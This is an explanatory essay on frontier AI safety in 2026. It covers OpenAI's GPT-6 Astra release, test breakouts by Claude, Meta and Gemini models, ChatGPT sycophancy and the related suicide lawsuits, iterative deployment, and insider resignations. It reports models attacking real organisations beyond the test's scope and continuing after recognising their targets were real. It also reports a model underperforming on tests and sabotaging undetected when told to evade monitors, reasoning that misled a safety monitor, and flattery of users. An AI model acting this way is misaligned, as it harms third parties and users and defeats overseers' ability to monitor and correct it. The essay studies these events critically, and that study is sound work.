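- In a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol without its product safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did.
- OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a released copy of Astra if it appears to exceed its permissions.
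- The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, and only a small group of testers at first had access to those abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow.

These are real improvements over Sol, and the limit on access resembles Anthropic's earlier restriction of Claude Mythos Preview. The simulation is less reassuring than its score suggests, because OpenAI had built lessons from the Hugging Face attack into its safety work on Astra, which made the new model especially likely to pass a test modelled on that attack. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The claim of better alignment has some outside support, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least of the 20 models in Gray Swan's comparison.

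OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that the monitoring has a weakness. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI replies that Astra did this under instruction and is less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. Even so, OpenAI was less able to see what Astra was doing when it released the model, its most dangerous so far, though it had added more safeguards than before.

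Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the remaining risk was acceptable. The framework made a difference because it gave the company a named level of danger to look for and a reason to delay if a model reached it, but it set no limit on how large the remaining risk could be.

### Who was watching for catastrophic risk

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. If the report is correct, OpenAI broke up the team after the attack on Hugging Face and before the decision on Astra.

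"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), adding that the leaders responsible for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reports that OpenAI says it changed only one leader. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW published the denial.

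The two accounts agree that senior staff now handle different dangers separately, and that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to work on recursive self-improvement. Placing risk specialists beside the engineers who build the models may help them notice problems sooner. But it may also leave nobody who can see several dangers at once, such as the hacking ability and misalignment that were both involved in the July attack. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders already made the formal decisions, so a change to the team doesn't show that OpenAI had abandoned the process.

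### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that in six of those runs Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the attacks. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

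In all four cases an outside company had built the exercise, and Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. By mistake, the connection was live. The models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on in all four runs.
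- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the case from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the company thinks the good outcome may have been luck.
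- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had reason to think that nothing was real. In September, after a fuller analysis, it called the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

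Anthropic's cases were milder than OpenAI's in that Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals of their own. But Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. Monitoring written reasoning can therefore fail when the reasoning misleads the monitor, as well as when a model leaves out its plans.

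In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about both figures because this time the models correctly identified the setting as simulated. The company has agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and will give METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

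On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident separate from these four. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. By then, four of the best-known developers had lost control of a test at least once, so poor management at a single company can't be the whole explanation.

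### Failure to contain, or a system that corrects itself

Critics can take these incidents as proof that developers cannot contain what they build. OpenAI's controls failed against its own models, and its staff missed or misjudged several warnings. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that the companies can no longer guarantee containment, and reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

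Defenders can point to the companies' responses as evidence that they cared about more than their reputations. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' responsibility a day after discovering it, invited outsiders in and stopped some of its most valuable work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. Anthropic looked for incidents that nobody had accused it of, published them and later replaced its own lenient verdict with a harsher one.

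Both readings fit the facts, but they concern different stages. The companies responded well once they knew, but they found out late. OpenAI learned of the attack after the victim had stopped it, and Anthropic found out up to seven months after the event. Correcting failures afterwards works when the damage is small enough to repair. It would offer little protection against a system whose first serious failure caused irreparable damage, which is the case the gravest version of the charge is about.

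The incidents also undercut developers' defence that they test models in isolation before exposing the public to them. Hugging Face and the other victims had not agreed to take part in these tests, which were supposed to be contained.

### What the cases say about released products

A few disclosed incidents can establish that models are able to break out during testing, but not how often they do. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but nobody knows how many of the other runs gave the model a real target to attack. The count also depends on who looks for incidents and who reports them. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until they do, a company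 with no reported incidents may be safer than its rivals or may not have looked for any.

The lack of safeguards in these tests matters a great deal when judging the risk from products. After the attack, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software controls could cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The companies ran these checks themselves, but their conclusion is plausible. Ordinary users also don't give a model impossible hacking tasks and leave it running for days. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how likely a chatbot is to act against its user.

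These incidents show how much depends on the safeguards. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and OpenAI sells the same model with protections. If half of all runs on such tasks went wrong without protections, protections that cut the failure rate a hundredfold would still let one run in 200 go wrong. Someone who tricks a model past its filters removes part of that protection.

The fact that the safeguards were off is a much weaker defence against the charge that developers are reckless in building these systems. Developers have to reduce safeguards to learn what a model can do, so every serious test of a dangerous ability recreates the conditions in which these incidents happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew they were running capable hacking agents without the usual protections, which gave them more reason to watch closely, but neither did so until after the attacks.

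## What happened after systems were released to the public

OpenAI has long argued that iterative deployment, or releasing models in steps, is a way to make AI safe. Experience with released products now goes back almost eight years, long enough to check this argument against what happened.

### The argument for releasing in steps

In February 2019, in its first staged release, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text. According to The Decoder, the company worried that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Larger versions followed, and the full model came out in November. In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its newer models. Two years later, it reported that misuse had often differed from what it had feared most, and that it could not have learned this without real-world use.

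In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI made this experience into a general policy. By releasing weaker systems first, it hoped to give people and governments time to adapt, and to avoid situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right". The policy works if four things are true:

1. Harm shows up early, while the system is weak or has few users.
2. Someone notices the harm and traces it to the system.
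3. The developer can repair the harm, or at least stop more of it.
4. The developer learns its lesson before the next release, and the lesson still holds for the next system.

GPT-2 is a weak test of the policy, because the model was too limited to do much damage. People still disagree about what to learn from its release. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy research, accused it of rewriting history. He saw the staged release as already an example of iterative deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* against concluding that OpenAI "looked silly" without understanding exactly why holding the model back was a mistake. The lack of any disaster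 can't settle the matter, because a precaution can be right even if the danger never appears.

### Bing and Grok

Microsoft built an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations the chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, according to the newspaper's later investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The conversations were so strange that users published them, so the harm was noticed early, and Microsoft soon made a simple repair by limiting how long a chat could last.

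The lesson didn't carry over well. In August 2025, two and a half years later, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers users' posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks there. Four days later, xAI said in a post on X that the cause was a change to Grok's instructions, which had been live for 16 hours, and not the underlying model. Some of the instructions told Grok to keep its replies engaging and not to be afraid of giving offence, and it had begun to echo extremist users. xAI removed those instructions and apologised.

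A fault this public is easy to notice and quick to reverse. But xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the posts and three days before it published its explanation. The company may have understood the cause by the launch, though it had left itself hardly any time to check the new model for related faults.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, flattering them and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

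OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. Engineers had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One of them rewarded the model for the kinds of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer by

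R = aM + bU

where M is the main score, U is users' approval, and a and b are the weights on each. A flattering answer scores 2 points lower than an honest one on M and 3 points higher on U. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −1.6 + 0.6 = −1, so the model learns to be honest. With equal weights of 0.5, flattery changes it by −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, and the model learns to flatter. Nobody has to want a flatterer for this to happen.

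Before launch, OpenAI got good results from its automated tests and from an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version while others kept the old one. Users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had already listed it as a behaviour to avoid and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

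OpenAI trusted the numbers over its testers and released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. Users complained at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the chatbot's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

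Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly cite this as a success. OpenAI found the fault quickly, withdrew the update, and published a frank account describing the launch as "the wrong call". It added tests for sycophancy and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

The success was only partial because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had gone too far. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5.

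A milder fault that lasts can do more damage than a glaring one. The total harm is roughly

users × harm per user per day × days

Suppose, for illustration, that the April version seriously harmed one user in a million each day and the March version harmed a quarter as many. With 500 million users, five days of the April version would harm 2,500 people. A hundred days of the March version, about the time from the rollback to GPT-5, would harm 12,500. Users noticed the April version's problem immediately because it was absurd, while many of those affected by the March version's problem enjoyed it.

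The episode also shows how gradual a release needs to be. OpenAI went from a small test group to hundreds of millions of people in two days. It could have used the test group to protect everyone else, but used it mainly to learn whether people liked the product. Critics who call this an experiment on the public are close to literally right, and part of the problem was that the experiment measured the wrong outcome.

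### Users in crisis

In March 2025, before the failed update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

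Some employees had seen the danger years before. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI later stopped working with Replika, an app whose users had become attached to chatbots built on OpenAI's model. Krueger says some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had learned of the danger through iterative deployment early enough to act, but it didn't act on the warning when it built its own chatbot.

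OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm. The finding is still awkward for OpenAI, because its product team treats frequent use as a sign of success.

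In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how many users were in difficulty. The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then. The last two columns show how much OpenAI thought a new version of GPT-5 had improved on deliberately hard conversations.

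| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated test score, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% |

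OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly alter the shares, because the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.05% of users were really planning suicide, and the detection system found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would report 0.15%, and two-thirds of the people it flagged would be false alarms. The system can also undercount, since some people in danger never say so. The figures also don't measure how ChatGPT affected anyone's state of mind. Many of these people would have been in distress without it, and it may have helped some of them.

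Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. On conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, the automated test suggests that failures fell from 73% to 8%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired answers, and they agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. The two comparisons start from different models, so the results needn't match, but the company had just learned that automated tests can be unreliable, which is a reason to be cautious about the automated result.

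OpenAI added many safeguards. A week after the first lawsuit over a user's death, it said it would send some sensitive conversations to its more careful reasoning models and strengthen protections for teenagers (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, and parents can receive an alert if a child appears to be planning self-harm. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who tested GPT-5 with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still unable to recognise a harmful pattern across a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

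Competition soon made it harder for OpenAI to apply what it had learned from the release. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality again.

### The lawsuits over deaths

One of the first cases concerned Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle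 that case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot had caused the deaths. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October, according to Futurism (October 2026), which shows that a company may not be able to pay for harm caused by the systems it releases.

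*Raine v. OpenAI* was the first such suit against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people closest to him and became his "suicide coach". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

OpenAI replied in court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company said he had got around its safety features and had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts that predated his use of ChatGPT. The family's lawyer answered that OpenAI had no explanation for how the chatbot behaved in Adam's last hours.

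An earlier illness does make it harder to prove that a chatbot caused a death. The point about misuse is a weaker defence of the release as responsible, because safeguards against suicide exist for people who are already ill and who may try to get around them. OpenAI had also admitted three months earlier that these safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined 12 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). A federal judge also let a case over a murder-suicide go ahead, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it was too similar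 to one in a state court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The rulings in the OpenAI cases concern where and how they will proceed, and don't decide who was to blame.

Some plaintiffs attack iterative deployment itself. Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents several families, accuses OpenAI of a strategy of "releasing powerful AI products to the public and learning from what happens". OpenAI would describe its policy in nearly the same words, but it counts the lessons as a benefit to future users. The families are complaining about what happened to the users it learned from.

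### Attackers with cheap models

Criminal misuse is harder to learn about by releasing a system, because attackers have reason to hide their activity. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

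This is fairly good news for defenders of gradual release. Ordinary measures such as prompt software updates still work, so society has had time to adapt in the way OpenAI hoped. But these measures protect only those who adopt them, and easier attacks can reach small organisations that once weren't worth the trouble. The NCSC could also judge only attacks that someone had noticed, and any that good practice fails to stop may be harder to detect.

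Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but nobody knows what share.

A developer can do little to reverse this kind of harm. It can close an abusive account on its own service, but it can't recall an open model. Iterative deployment works here only if defenders improve faster than the tools spread.

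### What Waymo can measure

The record of Waymo's driverless cars shows what good evidence about a released AI system looks like. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The calculation behind such a figure is simple:

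(Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles) ≈ 0.18

Waymo did the analysis itself, and outsiders may question its choice of comparable drivers. But they know which numbers to check.

Almost none of those numbers exist for chatbots and agents. A crash leaves damaged cars and often a police report, but a family may learn of a harmful conversation only by searching a dead relative's phone. Miles are also more alike than chats, since a recipe request and a night-long conversation about suicide each count as one chat. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers, but nobody knows whether a chatbot user in distress would otherwise have called a friend or spoken to no one. The products also keep changing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper also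 says that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than ordinary consumer products.

Without these numbers, people resort to counting incidents, which is a poor substitute. Fifty crises among a thousand users would be alarming, but fifty among 800 million may be fewer than chance would produce. More than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's weekly users died by suicide at the average world rate, about 1,300 would do so every week even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered that number by a tenth, the difference would be 130 deaths a week, which no list of lawsuits or press reports could reveal.

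Counts also depend on who is looking, as they did for the break-outs during testing. The number of lawsuits against OpenAI grew from one to about two dozen in less than a year, but publicity and specialised law firms could explain part of the rise. Bengio and colleagues describe a resulting "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

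Developers already give new versions to randomly chosen users and compare those users with everyone else, as OpenAI did in April 2025 to find out which version people liked. With users' agreement, developers could also compare the two groups' wellbeing and let outsiders check the results. This would answer the question about causation better than lawsuits, though it would still miss harm to third parties, such as a hacker's victims.

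Waymo's record also has limits. Roughly one death occurs for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been involved in only three or four, too few for a precise comparison. And on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Hundreds of millions of good miles hadn't ruled out a fault in an unusual setting, but California had the power to step in when it appeared. Congress has given no agency a similar power over frontier models.

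### Harm that allows no second attempt

For current products, it is reasonable for a company to defend releasing a model as a way to learn about its faults, provided the faults are obvious and the company can withdraw the model. The April update and Grok's outburst were both such cases. The defence is much weaker for slow, private harm to vulnerable people, which OpenAI wasn't looking for and some of its own staff had predicted. Withdrawing a model protects only later users, which is too late for anyone who has already died. A developer that wanted to rely on this defence would have to start with small groups, measure harm as carefully as popularity, and hold back a popular version when its testers were uneasy.

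Critics say the method fails altogether for superintelligence, because a first serious failure might leave nobody to learn from it. OpenAI replies that there will be no single decisive moment, and that if AI improves in many small steps, researchers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. This is the main point of disagreement, and OpenAI concedes part of the critics' case, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Flattery is visible in a model's answers, but a model that could hide its aims until it was powerful enough to act on them might give no small warnings.

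In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the dangers of release began to outweigh the benefits. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares that to an oil company promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison now looks somewhat harsh, because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might limit riskier models to trusted users, and in September 2026 it limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities to such users.

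Faster AI research could also make it harder to learn from released systems in time. OpenAI took about five months to get from the first strange emails in March 2025 to a safer default model in August. If AI research now moves at nearly twice its former pace, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, five months now brings almost as much progress as ten months once did. The companies would have to learn faster or release more slowly for this approach to work as well as it did for OpenAI's flattering chatbot.

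## What people inside the companies say

Employees see new models and hear colleagues argue about them months before the public sees them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more attention than any earlier insider's warning, but Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. He did this work at OpenAI until the last four months, which he spent at Anthropic.

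He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", he wrote in a passage quoted by CTech. In his view, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are racing to be first because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

His phrase "gambling with our lives" made his position sound cruder than it was. The Next Web points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it is under, rather than fake, and said that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

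In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He was saying that a responsible company would not build this technology under these conditions, not that Anthropic had broken a rule. Someone who believes that a careful developer makes the race safer can accept everything he reported and still reject that judgement.

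Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Anthropic had still issued no corporate response when The Next Web published its article, and the replies that drew attention came from individual employees. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, then asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of AI companies (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*). The council was considering a package of AI bills.

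### Those who agree and stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

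Most of the headlines were about Hubinger's 10%, but what he said about the missing plan is better evidence. His job is to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and he had good reason to give a more flattering answer. He has no such inside knowledge of the odds of extinction, which he has to estimate from arguments, like everyone else.

A defender of Anthropic could reply that the company doesn't need a finished plan yet because nobody has built a superintelligence. That is reasonable if Anthropic will wait to build one until it has a plan. But in February it dropped the promise that came closest to guaranteeing that it would wait.

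Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expressed a similar view of the danger in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. He hopes developers will slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards exist, and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them.

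His main argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that they are needed for defence. He expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to trick or blackmail people into helping them, and others to help design pathogens. Powerful, aligned AI could secure computer systems, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new protections. He adds that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

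But only an aligned system can be trusted as a defender, and Pachocki says progress on alignment may not keep far enough ahead of progress in intelligence. If it doesn't, a company that trains stronger models for defence could add to the danger it wants to defend against. He also writes that OpenAI is steering its research towards self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", although he doesn't think greatly speeding up research is right for the field as a whole. This is very close to the trap Coxon described.

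The words "for much longer" don't commit OpenAI to a date. According to Nolan, the company told reporters that on 28 August, nine days before the essay appeared, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. That is consistent with what Pachocki wrote, but almost any training schedule would be, because he didn't say how an outsider could tell that the limit had been reached.

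### What a resignation is evidence of

People have been leaving over similar concerns for years. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its safety work with him, resigned in May 2024, soon after Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders (Fortune, 2024). Miles Brundage left OpenAI that October, complaining of growing limits on what he could publish and saying that warnings from industry are "often dismissed as hype" (Fortune, 2024). Steven Adler announced his departure in January 2025.

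Employees' reasons for leaving vary, and some have little to do with a company's conduct. According to Gizmodo, Mrinank Sharma wrote when he left Anthropic in February 2026 that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one.

These departures show that people who worked on the systems believed in the danger, and that their employers knew they did. It is harder to say what they show about the size of the danger. The way to find out is to compare how likely such testimony would be if the risk were large with how likely it would be if the risk were small:

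new odds = old odds × P(testimony | large risk) ÷ P(testimony | small risk)

Suppose the companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a 0.2% chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year if the risk is large and a 0.1% chance if it is small. Nobody knows the real rates, so these are only illustrative. With these numbers, the probability of at least one such resignation is over 99.9% if the risk is large and 99.3% if it is small. The ratio is about 1.01, so news of one such resignation should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, even if 100 million people read it. But ten resignations in a year would multiply the odds that the risk is large by about seven.

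Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI. Hubinger, for example, studied alignment at MIRI before he joined, so his fear can't have come only from what he saw inside the company. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That could be because senior staff see more, but they may also have joined earlier, when the company was small and fear of AI was a stronger reason to work there.

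This problem has less effect on employees' testimony about what they observed. A researcher who was worried from the start can still report accurately that a monitor was missing or that a manager ignored a warning.

### A warning without documents

Coxon reported almost nothing of that kind. In the Fortune commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) called his post vague. He didn't identify a project to shut down, publish emails showing that leaders had ignored a danger, name anyone who should resign, or propose a law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

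Krietzberg is right about that, and a regulator couldn't learn from the post which rule a company had broken. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* urged readers to take the warnings seriously, but it also called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

The objection is weaker against Coxon's actual argument, which is that the race itself is reckless. The race is public, and Pachocki says openly that OpenAI is working towards self-improving AI, so Coxon doesn't need a leaked email to show that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing to build it. Documents would matter if he had claimed that the companies were hiding something worse.

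Insiders may also have legal reasons to be vague, though these don't make up for the missing evidence. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection if they spoke out. According to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made the same complaint about the signatories that Forlini later made about Coxon. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Alexander says this refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.

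Forlini does see some value in Coxon's post, because it may make it easier for colleagues to speak without having to prove a case.

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by members of Congress that cites The New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers add that OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August.

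If the account is accurate, employees identified the safeguard that later turned out to be missing, and executives put the launch schedule first. That would be more damaging than any estimate of extinction risk. But the account is second-hand, and the public hasn't seen the warnings. The documents that Forlini asked for would be most useful here.

### Fear as marketing

The timing of the latest warnings encouraged the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to promote their products or to win rules that shut out competitors. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a public offering that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own.

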